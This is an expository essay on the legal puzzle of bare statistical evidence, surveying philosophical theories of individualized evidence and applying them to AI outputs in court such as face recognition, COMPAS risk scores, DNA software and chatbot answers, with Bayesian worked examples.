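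Both groups put the probability at about 80%, but those who heard from the attendant were much more likely to hold the company liable. Psychologists call this the Wells effect.

In a third version, an investigator compared the tyre tracks on the dog with ten buses from each company. The tracks matched eight of Blue Bus's buses and two of Grey Bus's. They came from the accident itself and, like the attendant's log, made Blue Bus 80% likely to be responsible. Mock jurors were still reluctant to hold the company liable, as they were with the traffic figure.

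Wells suggested that evidence affects verdicts only if jurors' beliefs about the facts would change what they think of the evidence. A juror who decides that the bus was grey must also conclude that the attendant made a mistake, but can go on believing the traffic figure. Later experiments did not support this. Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, found the most consistent support for the explanation that people hesitate to hold a defendant liable when they can easily imagine a scenario in which the defendant did nothing wrong. However, direct measures of what participants imagined did not fully account for their verdicts.

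Niedermeier and his colleagues also had a computer program state a conclusion about Blue Bus's liability, to test whether people prefer to rely on other people. Tripp reports that participants accepted the program's conclusion as readily as a human witness's. A Korean study, Seok and Kim's *평결 판단에서 웰스효과의 확인과 평결 오류 위험성 지각의 영향*, gave 46 students either the tyre tracks alone or the tracks with testimony that included the witness's belief. Both groups gave similar probabilities, but the students who had only the tracks were more reluctant to find against the company.

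The witness's belief was no more reliable than the tracks it was based on, so part of the reluctance to rely on bare numbers seems to be a reaction to wording. A lawyer could overcome it by having a person or program state the conclusion outright. This is a reason for caution about treating the intuition as a guide to justice. Any theory that defends it has to find a difference in the evidence itself.

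### What caused the evidence

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson thought the difference between individualized evidence and bare statistics was causal. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), she imagined a driver who swerves to avoid a weaving taxi in a town where six cabs in ten belong to Red Cab. If a witness says the cab looked red, the cab's being red would explain why it looked that way. If Red Cab had given its drivers a party that evening that turned into a drunken brawl, the party would help explain the accident. The evidence and the accident may also share a cause, such as the drunkenness of a driver who crashes a red cab four blocks further on. Red Cab's share of the cabs has none of these connections with the accident.

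Thomson would count some statistics as individualized evidence, such as figures showing that a company's workforce differs sharply in racial composition from the local population. An intention to discriminate could explain both those figures and the company's refusal to hire a particular applicant.

Thomson argues for requiring such evidence because jurors who declare someone guilty know that others will punish that person, so they need more than a true belief. A jury that convicts a guilty man by tossing a coin has treated him unjustly. In her example, Alfred's friend Bert has bought five of the hundred tickets in a lottery. Alfred has good reason to think that Bert will lose, but he does not know it, and if Bert does lose, it is "just luck" that Alfred was right. Thomson holds that a jury relying on Red Cab's market share is in the same position. Evidence with the right causal connection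 would guarantee that the verdict was true, and the standard of proof sets how sure the jury must be that it has such a guarantee.

The usual objection to preferring individualized evidence is that eyewitnesses are often less reliable than statistics. Thomson accepts this, because she doesn't think the value of individualized evidence is that it makes a claim more probable. But that makes it harder to see what the defendant gains from requiring it. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher ask people to imagine two legal systems, one that requires evidence to have some special property of this kind and one that doesn't but makes fewer mistakes. An innocent defendant would surely choose the more accurate system.

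Thomson also has to say when a causal connection is specific enough. The tyre tracks are individualized evidence that a bus with those tyres hit the dog, but not evidence of that kind against either company, since both own such buses. She discusses a similar case in which a witness sees a one-legged, left-handed, bald and very tall man commit a murder. If a hundred men fit that description, the testimony is not individualized evidence against any one of them. If the killer also had a single eye in the middle of his forehead, and only one living man has such an eye, the testimony becomes individualized evidence against that man. This account fits the mock jurors' reluctance about the tracks, but it also means much ordinary trace evidence, such as a common shoe print, is not individualized evidence against the defendant.

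### If the defendant had not done it

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher begin with sensitivity. A verdict is sensitive to the truth if the court would not have reached that verdict had it been false. If a red bus had hit Mrs Brown, Blue Bus would still have owned 80% of the buses, so the statistical evidence would have been the same. A witness who saw a red bus would probably have said so.

Ross points out that the sensitivity requirement, taken strictly, rules out every false verdict, including one based on several honest and convincing witnesses who were all mistaken. Yet courts surely act properly when they rely on such witnesses. A defender of sensitivity could apply it to types of evidence instead of single verdicts, and ask whether evidence of a given type usually changes with the facts.

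Enoch and his colleagues argue that sensitivity matters more than accuracy because the law should give people a reason to behave well. If the rodeo's attendance figures are enough to make any spectator liable, a spectator who pays for a seat is as likely to be held liable as one who climbs the fence. Similarly, a dominant bus company would gain less from driving carefully if courts blamed it for every unexplained accident.

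This gives sensitivity a practical purpose, but the effect may be small. A bus company is still liable for accidents people can trace to it, and unidentified buses must be rare. Ross adds that relying on statistics could also create useful incentives, because spectators would ask for receipts and bus companies would track their vehicles by GPS.

### Errors that need no explanation

The philosopher Martin Smith holds that a court should find against a party only if the evidence gives the verdict what he calls normic support, meaning that the verdict could not be false without some special explanation. In his example, a hundred televisions leave a shop during a riot, and only one of them was paid for. The police stop Joel, who is carrying one of the hundred. If he turns out to be the customer who paid, that needs no special explanation, because somebody had to be. But if a witness testifies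 to seeing Joel grab the television and run, and Joel is innocent, there must be some explanation, perhaps that the witness lied or mistook him for somebody else.

Smith accepts that a DNA match cannot provide this support by itself, since coincidental matches sometimes happen and need no special explanation. The philosopher Marcello Di Bello worries that the same reasoning would exclude fingerprints and other evidence whose errors are well understood. It might also exclude some eyewitness testimony, since mistaking a stranger's face in bad light is hardly abnormal.

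Sarah Moss and Georgi Gardiner both ask which possibilities of error the evidence rules out. Moss argues that a civil court must know that the defendant is probably liable, which requires ruling out certain ways of being wrong. Her account avoids one difficulty, because a court can know that a claim is probable even if the claim turns out to be false. Gardiner argues that the standard of proof determines which innocent explanations a court may ignore, and that a higher standard lets it ignore fewer. A court could not ignore the possibility that Joel paid, and the figure of 99 in 100 does not rule it out.

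These theories describe the gap in the evidence well, but they need a rule for deciding which possibilities count. A court has to explain why it must consider that the bus might have been red but may ignore the possibility that the witness misread its colour. Without such a rule, a judge could call a possibility relevant whenever the verdict felt wrong.

### Doubts about the number

Steele and Colyvan (2023), in *Meta-uncertainty and the proof paradoxes*, object that most of these theories add a contested property to evidence when ordinary probability, applied carefully, might be enough. They suspect the imaginary cases mislead because readers have to accept the figures without question. In a real lawsuit, someone would ask whether blue buses run at that hour or use that street, and whether one company's drivers have more accidents. The figure also depends on the group the lawyer chooses.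 A rodeo spectator belongs to a crowd of whom 70% may not have paid, but perhaps also to the group of people who have never trespassed.

Steele and Colyvan call this meta-uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the model that produced the number. In their example of a DNA match, if one unrelated person in 1.1 million has the profile, the likelihood ratio is 1.1 million, assuming that the sample came from the culprit and the laboratory made no mistake. If contamination or a mix-up produces a false match once in 10,000 tests, the chance of a reported match for an innocent person is about one in 10,000. The likelihood ratio then falls to roughly 10,000, and a more precise profile could hardly raise it.

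Steele and Colyvan argue that bare statistics are an extreme case of this problem, although all evidence, including witness testimony, depends on assumptions. A precise figure makes it easy to overlook doubts that nobody has measured, and a case that rests on one figure has no other support if the figure is wrong. Other evidence provides some protection. If Blue Bus has 80% of the traffic and the tyre tracks favour it by 4 to 1, the odds that the bus was theirs rise to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. If someone then discredits the traffic survey, the tracks are still evidence against Blue Bus.

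The prisoner case is harder for this theory because its numbers are certain by definition. Steele and Colyvan say that readers may not really accept that certainty, or may think it unfair to single out one prisoner from a hundred who are equally suspect. They doubt that people would object as strongly to convicting all hundred. This seems the weakest part of their argument, since the court would then know it was convicting an innocent man. The legal scholar Alexander Nunn regards relying on such evidence as a violation of due process.

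### Comparing two stories

The law professor Ronald Allen thinks the puzzle comes from a mistaken view of trials. On the usual view, a civil court compares the probability that the claimant's case is true with the probability that it is false. In *On the Significance of Batting Averages and Strikeout Totals*, Allen proposes comparing the two sides' cases instead. He and Michael Pardo later developed this into a theory that jurors choose the better explanation of the evidence. Under their theory, a criminal jury should convict only if there is a plausible explanation that includes guilt and none that includes innocence.

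On this view, the blue bus evidence favours neither side, because we can explain Blue Bus's 80% share equally well whether a blue or a red bus hit Mrs Brown. Edward Cheng, another law professor, similarly argues that the share is equally probable in either case, so the likelihood ratio is one.

The difficulty is that juries sometimes need frequencies. An English jury convicted Sally Clark in 1999 of murdering her two baby sons, after a paediatrician put the chance of two natural deaths in such a family at one in 73 million. The figure was unsound because it treated the deaths as independent. Even a sound figure would have been little use to the jury without the chance that a mother would kill two babies, which is also tiny. Murder and natural causes could each explain the deaths, so the jury needed the frequencies to choose between them. The Court of Appeal overturned the conviction in 2003.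 Allen and Pardo could reply that frequencies help to make an explanation plausible, but then Blue Bus's 80% share should also help Mrs Brown's case.

### Accepting the numbers

Some scholars think courts should accept bare statistics. In *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence* (2020), Krauss argues that they should be enough for a criminal conviction or a civil judgment. Shaviro, in *Statistical-Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, suggests that the only difference between convicting a prisoner from the yard and convicting on an eyewitness's word may be that the risk of error is visible in the yard case, while nobody calculates the risk in eyewitness cases. Callen, in *Adjudication and the Appearance of Statistical Evidence*, replies that Shaviro's criticism of *Smith v. Rapid Transit* depends on flawed assumptions about the nature of proof.

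In *The Limits of the Preponderance of the Evidence Standard* (1982), David Kaye argued that the one defendant most likely to be responsible should usually pay all the damages, even if that probability is below half, the ordinary civil threshold. But Kaye also thought a court should be suspicious when a claimant offers only a statistic. Mrs Brown could have looked up the bus timetable, and if she didn't, the court might reasonably suspect that it would have hurt her case. This is a sensible reason to reject her claim, but it does not help the prisoner, because nobody is hiding better evidence about him.

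Courts have sometimes accepted statistics when claimants could not have obtained better evidence. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman had developed cancer linked to a drug that several companies sold, and she could not identify the maker. California's Supreme Court allowed liability in proportion to market share. British courts have held employers responsible for asbestos diseases because of the risk they created, even when nobody could prove whose asbestos caused the illness. These cases closely resemble the blue bus problem, except that every defendant had sold the drug or exposed the worker to asbestos, whereas a bus company whose buses were nowhere near the accident has done nothing wrong.

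Bare statistics are harder to accept in much of continental Europe, where judges must be personally convinced of the facts even in civil cases. Wright, an American law professor, notes that where the law demands such conviction, statistical probability alone is not enough, however high.

Hardly anyone would accept every correct statistic as evidence. A figure showing that people of the defendant's race commit a crime more often could slightly raise the probability of guilt, but using it would put innocent members of that group at greater risk of wrongful conviction than other innocent people.

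### A match in the database

DNA databases have brought this problem into real trials. A cold hit is a match that police find by comparing DNA from a crime with a database when they have no suspect. Steele and Colyvan discuss the case of John Puckett. Somebody raped and murdered a young nurse in San Francisco in 1972, and the investigation stalled for thirty years. In 2004 the police compared the DNA with 338,000 profiles in California's offender database, and only Puckett's matched. He was 71. The jury convicted him after hearing that one random person in 1.1 million would match, that he had lived in the area in 1972, and that he had a 1977 conviction for sexual assault.

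If the killer had not been in the database, a search of that size would still have had about a 26% chance of producing at least one coincidental match. The match is strong evidence, but the probability of guilt also depends on how many people could have committed the crime. If the killer could have been any of 2.2 million men, about two innocent men would also have the profile, and the probability of Puckett's guilt based on the match alone would be roughly one in three. His address and record raise that considerably. On these figures, though, the jury could not reasonably have convicted him on the match alone.

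Modern DNA profiles make a coincidental match very unlikely. In *Missouri v. Abdelmalik* (2008), an appeal court accepted that a DNA match could be enough for a conviction if the chance that the DNA came from somebody else was one in a quintillion. No other person on earth is likely to have such a profile. The court also required that the DNA be in a place, quantity and form "inconsistent with casual contact". This condition matters as much as the probability, because an innocent person can leave DNA on a door handle. The main remaining doubts are about contamination and laboratory error, which the figure does not measure.

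Theories that reject the blue bus evidence differ on cold hits. Martin Smith would not convict on a match alone. Enoch and Fisher would allow it, partly because someone who stays away from the crime has little reason to fear a match. Thomson's reasoning about the one-eyed man also supports conviction when only one person has the profile. Her theory fits the two American cases best, since a match to a profile that several people may share needs other evidence, while a match to a practically unique one mainly needs proof of how the DNA got there.

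### What each theory requires

The theories give a court different things to look for in a piece of evidence:

- For Thomson, the disputed fact should have helped to cause the evidence, been caused by it, or shared a cause with it. The connection should involve a feature that distinguishes the defendant from the other candidates.
- For Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, the evidence would probably have been different if the defendant had not done it, so that obeying the law lowers a person's risk of losing in court.
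- For Martin Smith, if the verdict is false despite the evidence, there should be some special explanation, such as a lie or a malfunction.
- For Moss and Gardiner, the evidence should rule out the innocent explanations that the court may not ignore.
- For Steele and Colyvan, the number should survive questions about its data, its assumptions and the choice of group, and preferably have independent evidence to support it.
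- For Allen and Pardo, one side's story should explain the evidence better than the other's.
- For those who accept bare statistics, the probability should be correct and high enough for the standard of proof. Kaye would add that the proponent should not have left out better evidence that was easy to get.

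## Individualized evidence: whether an AI output is about this case

These requirements, read strictly, seem to rule out most AI outputs, because the systems learned from data about other people. A face recognition system has processed millions of photographs of strangers, and a risk score reflects what earlier defendants did after their release. Someone who would not hold a bus company liable just because it owns most of the buses should apparently object to both. The psychologist Gordon Allport made this objection to statistics about delinquents in 1942, as Recht (2025) recounts in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. Allport denied that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending just because 80% of such delinquents reoffend. In *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, Chiao (2023) describes the thought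 behind the objection as a distinction between what is true of many people just like you and what is true of you. He suspects that this thought explains much of the unease about algorithms in court, though he does not share that unease.

### What a system learned and what it responds to

The objection confuses how a system was trained with what its output depends on. A radiologist learns to recognise fractures from thousands of other people's X-rays. When she examines a claimant's X-ray, her report depends on the claimant's bone, and nobody would call it a statistic about other patients. Similarly, a face recognition system gets its weights from training on strangers' faces, but its output in a robbery case depends on the still from the shop's camera, which recorded light from the robber's face.

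A risk score uses a different kind of input, such as the defendant's age and arrest record, which are facts about him but not traces of the event in dispute. Anyone with the same entries gets the same score, whatever they did or will do. A chatbot's answer can depend on either kind of input, according to what somebody types in.

Chiao thinks machine learning in general conflicts with the intuition. He points out that a language model completes "The first person to walk on the moon was" with "Neil Armstrong" because those words are the likeliest to follow in its training text. He says the same of systems that label a pattern of pixels "dog" or a set of facts "recidivism". This is a fair account of training, but a dog in front of the camera causes the pixels, while a future crime cannot have caused the entries in a criminal record. To decide whether an output is about the case, a court therefore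 has to ask where the input came from as well as how the system was trained.

Training still affects how much to trust the output. A radiologist who has seen only adult bones may misread a child's, and a face recognition system may respond to yellow light in a photograph instead of the face.

### Whether all evidence is statistical underneath

Chiao replies that eyewitness evidence also depends on generalizations about how well people see, remember and report. He compares two bail hearings. In one, the judge defers to an algorithm that weighs the arrestee's age, sex and alleged offence. In the other, the judge personally considers the arrestee's age, record, demeanour, unemployment and drug use. Both decisions depend on generalizations about people like the arrestee, but researchers have tested only the algorithm's. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill gave a similar answer to doctors who rejected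 statistics because every patient is unique. He asked how, if that were so, past patients could be a basis for treating the next one.

Generalizations are everywhere, but they serve different purposes. "Witnesses in this light name the right colour 80% of the time" is a generalization about a source, and it helps the court decide how far to trust a report that the accident produced. "Blue Bus owns 80% of the buses" is a generalization about the defendant, and there is no report for it to support. A validation study of face recognition software resembles the statement about witnesses, while a table of reoffending rates resembles the one about buses.

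Chiao mainly argues that courts always have some reason to prefer accurate verdicts, even when other values outweigh it. He would therefore judge a type of evidence by its results over many cases. If the police in the prison yard case also suspected the 9,900 people in the nearby town, the rule "anyone who was in the yard is guilty" would clear 9,900 of the 9,901 innocent people. If the police already knew that the attackers were in the yard, the same rule would clear nobody. The value of a statistic thus depends on what the court already knows. Similarly, a face search that narrows millions of people to fifty is very useful, but being on the list doesn't distinguish Smith from the other forty-nine.

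His example of a machine that might take over some fact-finding from courts is the automatic speed camera. This is a weak test of his argument, because even someone who insists on individualized evidence could accept a camera that measures the speed of the particular car.

Recht explains why judging by averages favours statistics. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that correctly predicts that a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg will make a better prediction for this Friday. Meehl still wanted to score human experts on their whole record. On that measure, a later review of 136 comparisons found formulas clearly better than experts in 46%, about equal in 48% and clearly worse in under 6%. A defendant on trial, however, is asking whether something about this case, like the broken leg, makes the general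 figure wrong.

In *Just probabilities*, Lee-Stronach (2023) accepts that standards of proof are probability thresholds, but argues that working out the relevant probability requires causal as well as statistical information. This approach suits AI evidence because it lets a court use an AI system's numerical output while still asking what produced it.

### Loomis and the risk score

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other charges on the understanding that the judge could consider them at sentencing. A report for the judge included scores that the COMPAS program had calculated from Loomis's criminal file and an interview with him. The scores, on scales of one to ten, showed a high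 risk of offending before trial, of reoffending in general and of violent reoffending. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized", and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis argued that the score had denied him due process because COMPAS was a trade secret whose accuracy he could not check, because it took his sex into account, and because it relied on group data although he had a right to an individualized sentence. His expert compared COMPAS to car insurance, where companies sort drivers into groups by risk, and added that the judge did not know which state's population the program had compared Loomis with. According to the developer's guide, the tool predicted group behaviour. The state's corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed offender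 with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision would score medium or high for violence without ever having committed a violent offence.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the challenge but restricted how judges may use the score. It accepted that letting a score decide a sentence would raise due process problems. It also reasoned that the score, considered with other evidence, could give the judge fuller information and so help to individualize the sentence. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, or as the determinative factor in deciding whether the offender can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. The report must also warn that the method is secret, that scores identify high-risk groups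 and not particular high-risk individuals, that some studies have raised concerns about racial bias, that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that its developers did not design it for sentencing.

These limits fit the facts of the case badly, since ruling out probation comes very close to deciding to imprison. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the trial judge later said it would have been the same without COMPAS, and the court concluded that the score had carried little or no weight. The ruling is therefore a weak test of what happens when a score does carry weight. The law professor Christopher Slobogin doubted that judges could follow the warnings. He predicted in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* that a high score will make a minimum sentence much less likely, other things being equal.

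The corrections department had a better answer to the complaint about group data. It expected its staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases because of circumstances that the program could not take into account. Decisions can then reflect those circumstances, provided that staff and judges do override the score.

Sentencing also differs from a trial in what the court has to find. A verdict concerns a past event, which may have left traces, while a risk assessment concerns a possible future event, which cannot have left any. Chiao borrows a distinction from the philosopher Susan Haack between "he will probably do it" and "probably, he did it". In the first, the probability is part of the claim itself, so a group figure at least answers the question. In the second, the probability expresses the court's uncertainty about a fact.

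### The argument of Schmidt and colleagues

Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, ask whether software that works with statistics can ever produce more than bare statistical evidence. They use Martin Smith's theory, on which evidence supports a verdict if it would take more explaining for the evidence to be misleading than for it to be right. They prefer it to Thomson's causal theory and the sensitivity theory because a court has to classify evidence before it knows what happened. If a witness honestly mistakes a green taxi for a red one, the causal and sensitivity theories in their simple form would class the testimony with market-share evidence. On Smith's theory, the testimony is individualized whether or not it is true.

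On this theory, Schmidt and colleagues treat COMPAS scores as bare statistics. If someone with a high score never reoffends, no explanation is needed, because some members of every high-risk group don't reoffend. They contrast this with the testimony of a mother who has watched her son take harder drugs, become less reliable and get into more and more trouble with the law. If he suddenly stopped offending, people would look for a reason, such as a religious conversion or a stable relationship.

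They concede that common law courts admit some evidence at sentencing that they would exclude at trial. But they see the same injustice in a longer sentence based on what similar people do. They add the philosopher Renée Jorgensen's argument that making others safer does not justify punishing anyone more than their own conduct deserves. The prospect of a lighter sentence can also encourage offenders to reform only if their own efforts can affect the prediction.

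The mother's testimony is the weak point, because she may be biased and the comparisons since Meehl suggest that a formula would often predict at least as well as an expert, let alone a relative. Schmidt and colleagues admit that individualized testimony may still be unreliable, so their case against risk scores is mainly about fairness. It justifies not using a score to lengthen a sentence, but gives less reason not to use one to release a low-risk prisoner.

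They reach a different conclusion about DNA software. Police arrested Martell Chubbs in 2012 for the 1977 rape and murder of a young woman, after his profile in a national database matched DNA from the scene. One laboratory put the chance of a random match with a Black person at one in 10,000. TrueAllele later calculated a likelihood ratio of 1.62 quintillion, again using unrelated Black people for the comparison. In 2016 Chubbs pleaded no contest, so no jury had to decide whether a match was enough.

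Schmidt and colleagues argue that the DNA match is more than bare statistics because the court should look for the best explanation of it. If Chubbs left the DNA, a single chain of events explains why the two profiles agree. If he did not, one chain leads from the real killer to the scene, another leads from Chubbs to the database, and the profiles agree by an enormous coincidence. That coincidence would have no further explanation, which is why the match can look like bare statistics at first. They then argue that an explanation clearly better than its rivals is also the more normal one, so the match provides the support that Martin Smith's theory requires. The bus company's market share provides no such support, because a red bus would explain the accident just as well as a blue one.

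Schmidt and colleagues apply this reasoning only to extreme figures. If the probability that the suspect left the DNA were 95%, they would call the match bare statistics, because a coincidence would no longer be surprising. But the two stories would have the same structure at 95% as they do in Chubbs's case, with one chain of events in one story and two in the other. Whether a match counts as more than bare statistics therefore seems to depend mostly on the size of the number, although Schmidt and colleagues insist that explanation and probability are different kinds of support. For example, they estimate that about 800,000 Black men lived in California in 1977, so roughly 80 of them would match by chance at the first laboratory's figure of one in 10,000.

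There may be a simpler argument for their conclusion. Once a coincidence is practically impossible, a DNA match can be misleading mainly because of contamination, a mix-up of samples or an innocent transfer of DNA. Each of these is the kind of special explanation Martin Smith has in mind, and the defence can investigate it. But philosophers have found cases in which merely statistical evidence meets his test. Silva's *Legal Standards of Proof* argues that the theory can survive them.

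### Which group the number describes

A figure about a group also depends on which group someone chooses, which is known as the reference class problem. Aaron Roth and Alexander Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a version of the rodeo case. Of 1,000 spectators, only ten paid. Ten spectators were boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The probability that he did not pay is 99% if the court treats him as a spectator, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian.

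These figures happen to settle the matter. Nine of the people who paid were scouts and two were Canadians, but only ten people paid, so somebody must be both, and that can only be Alfred. Courts will rarely have such conclusive figures. If twenty people had paid, the figures would fit either answer.

Lawyers can exploit the choice of comparison group. In *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (2009), Edward Cheng imagines a woman who blames a chemical spill for her cancer and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. She will compare herself with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, and the company will compare her with smokers. Using every fact about her would leave a group of one, which is too small to calculate a rate. Cheng notes the same problem in valuing property by comparable houses. It would also affect a program that estimates lost profits from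 the results of similar companies, and a claimant will prefer fast-growing ones.

Cheng suggests that courts choose a group the way statisticians choose between models. A group that is too broad ignores useful information, and one that is too narrow picks up chance variation, so statisticians score each candidate on how well it balances these two problems. The court only has to pick the better of the two groups that the parties propose. This could work well in disputes between companies with access to data. It would have helped Loomis less, because the developer had already chosen the groups and kept the method secret. The parties disagreed about how COMPAS used his sex. The state said that the program compared men with other men, while Loomis thought that it might count being male as a risk factor.

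Machine learning eases the problem when a system makes many predictions. Suppose two equally accurate risk scores disagree about 500 people, with one putting their average risk at 70% and the other at 30%. If researchers find that 160 of them (32%) reoffended, the developers of the first score know it is wrong for this group and can correct it. Roth and Tolbert show that two well-justified scores cannot keep disagreeing sharply about a large share of the population. However, the scores may still disagree about the person a judge is sentencing.

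Traces still have some of this problem. An analyst has to choose a population when calculating how rare a DNA profile is, though the choice hardly matters when the figure is something like one in a quintillion. A face recognition error rate depends on the photographs in the study. *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (2026) describes a figure that could be anywhere from 40% to 95%, depending on which hidden subgroup the crime belongs to.

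### Sorting the outputs

One question makes the theories easier to apply: would the output have been different if the defendant had been innocent?

The *map pin* is individualized evidence by both Thomson's and Martin Smith's tests. If the Border Patrol agents had arrested the man in Mexico, the GPS device would have recorded different coordinates and the pin would have appeared south of the border. The place of arrest caused the reading, which meets Thomson's test. A misplaced pin would need some explanation, such as a faulty device or a reading taken after the agents had moved him, which meets Smith's.

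The DNA calculation also depends on what happened. If Smith had never touched the gun, his DNA would probably not be on it, and the software would usually report a low ratio. The population figures show how rare his profile is, but the link to him comes from the swab. However, the output depends on whether he contributed DNA, not on whether he fired the gun, so it would be the same if he had innocently moved the gun the day before. A match with a modest ratio, such as 50, could also easily be a coincidence, so Martin Smith's theory would not treat it as enough.

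The theories disagree about the *face match*. The robber's face helped to produce the still, so there is a causal link, and if somebody else had robbed the shop, Smith would probably not have appeared in the results. But almost everyone on a list of fifty candidates is innocent. If Smith turned out to be innocent too, that would need no special explanation, just as none is needed if a man carrying a television during a riot turns out to be the customer who paid. The list is individualized evidence that the robber looked something like Smith. As evidence that Smith was the robber, it is close to bare statistics until a trained examiner or some independent evidence separates him from the others. A match from a single comparison with an existing suspect would be much better evidence.

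The *risk score* would be much the same if the defendant were innocent of the present charge, because most of its inputs are older than the alleged crime. Prosecutors should therefore not use it to prove guilt. When used to predict reoffending, it would also be the same whether or not he was going to reoffend. Thomson's theory is perhaps more favorable to the score than the others, since an addiction might cause both his past arrests and a future crime, but the score doesn't show that he has the addiction. National Magazine reports that the developer of COMPAS denies that the program uses AI, because it does not learn or change over time. Whether it counts as AI makes no difference here, since a printed table with the same inputs would also be bare statistics about this defendant's future.

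### The chatbot's answer

Whether the *chatbot answer* is about this case depends on the prompt. Suppose an officer types only that Smith is 22, unemployed and has a conviction for theft, and asks whether he robbed the shop. Nothing in the prompt comes from the robbery, so the model would give the same answer about any man who fits the description, guilty or not. The answer is also weaker evidence than a bus company's market share, which at least comes from counting buses. It rests on no count and reflects how often the model's training text associates such men with robbery. That text includes newspapers and crime novels, which don't portray a representative sample of robbers. The answer is therefore a stereotype, even if it comes with a stated confidence of 90%.

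If the officer uploads the case file instead, the model has the neighbour's statement, the examiner's report on the photographs and Smith's alibi. The robbery helped produce some of these documents. If Smith were innocent, the file would probably be different, and the answer might be too. The answer can therefore pass the causal and sensitivity tests indirectly, through these documents, much as a detective's opinion of the file can.

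When a chatbot draws a conclusion from the case file, the court already has the evidence behind it. Suppose a neighbour's statement multiplies the odds of guilt by four. If the chatbot's conclusion depends on that statement and the jurors treat it as a separate piece of evidence of the same strength, they will multiply the odds by sixteen. That could be justified if there were two independent witnesses, but here there is only one witness and a commentary on her statement. If the chatbot's output points to something useful, such as a train timetable that contradicts the alibi, the prosecutor can show the jury the timetable, and the chatbot's opinion adds nothing to it.

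A real file contains descriptions as well as traces, so it may be unclear which of them produced the answer. An expert could delete everything that connects Smith to the robbery, leave his age, address and criminal record, and ask again. If the model still names him, the original answer may have depended little on the evidence. The model may also have been trained on newspaper reports of Smith's arrest, in which case its answer may reflect the suspicion that the trial is supposed to test. To rule that out, the expert would have to repeat the experiment with a model trained before the robbery.

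## Confidence: what a model's number means against a standard of proof

If an officer asks a chatbot how sure it is that Smith robbed the shop, the reply will usually contain a figure such as 95%. That figure does not by itself show that the standard of proof is met, because the numbers that come with AI outputs can mean four different things, and the standard concerns only one of them.

### Four numbers

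A *similarity score* measures how alike two items are, on a scale the developer chose. If face recognition software gives the robber's still and Smith's photograph a score of 0.83, that does not mean there is an 83% chance that they show the same man. If the developer squared every score, this one would become 0.69, and the software would still rank the candidates in the same order.

A *stated confidence* is a model's figure for how likely its answer is to be right. A system that sorts pictures into categories produces this figure in the same calculation as its answer, while a chatbot generates it as text, like the rest of its reply.

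A *likelihood ratio* compares how probable the evidence is under two hypotheses. Testers can calculate one for a similarity score. Suppose 3% of pairs of photographs of the same person score close to 0.83, compared with 0.01% of pairs of different people. Such a score is then 300 times more probable if the still shows Smith than if it shows someone else. DNA mixture software reports likelihood ratios directly.

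A standard of proof refers to the *probability that the claim is true given all the evidence*. That probability depends on the likelihood ratio, how probable the claim was beforehand, and everything else the court has heard, including Smith's alibi.

A detective who testifies that the software was "83% sure" has turned a similarity score into a probability and skipped every step in between.

### From a face match to a probability

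Bayes' theorem, which gave the odds in the blue bus case, supplies those steps:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before considering the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 4 to 1 give a probability of 4/5, or 80%.

Suppose the police search a gallery of 1,000,000 photographs, and there is an 80% chance that the culprit is in it. If he is, the software matches him 99% of the time. It wrongly matches an innocent person once in 100,000 comparisons. The software returns Smith as a match.

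The likelihood ratio is 99% divided by 0.001%, or 99,000. Before the search, Smith was one of a million people who shared an 80% chance, so his prior odds were about 0.8 in a million. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.079, or a probability of about 7%.

Counting people gives the same answer. A search like this produces, on average, about ten innocent matches and 0.79 guilty ones, so Smith is one of roughly eleven people, and nothing yet distinguishes him from the rest.

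The figure depends on how many matches came back. If Smith was the only one, the probability rises to about 28%, and if there were twenty, it falls to about 4%. The defence therefore needs the full list, which the prosecutors in the Knight case did not hand over. If the error rate predicts ten matches, a lone match should raise suspicion, because somebody may have trimmed the list or the error rate may be wrong.

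To raise the probability to 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, the prosecution needs other evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 240. A rare pair of shoes found in Smith's flat would be enough if the robber certainly wore such shoes and only one innocent man in 240 owns them.

That evidence has to be independent of the search, and an eyewitness identification often isn't. Suppose a shop assistant would pick out the real robber 60% of the time and a random innocent man 1% of the time. Her identification would have a likelihood ratio of 60 and raise the probability to about 83%. But the software chose Smith because he looks like the robber. If she would pick an innocent lookalike 20% of the time, the ratio is only 3, and the probability is about 19%.

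### Two fallacies

The *prosecutor's fallacy* confuses the probability of a match if Smith is innocent with the probability that Smith is innocent if he matches. In this example, the first is 1 in 100,000 and the second is about 93%. A prosecutor who commits the fallacy might tell the jury that there is only one chance in 100,000 that Smith is innocent, because the software matches an innocent man only once in 100,000 times. The jury in the Collins case may have made the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that even if the figure of one couple in 12 million had been sound, prior odds of one in six million would have left the probability of guilt at about two thirds.

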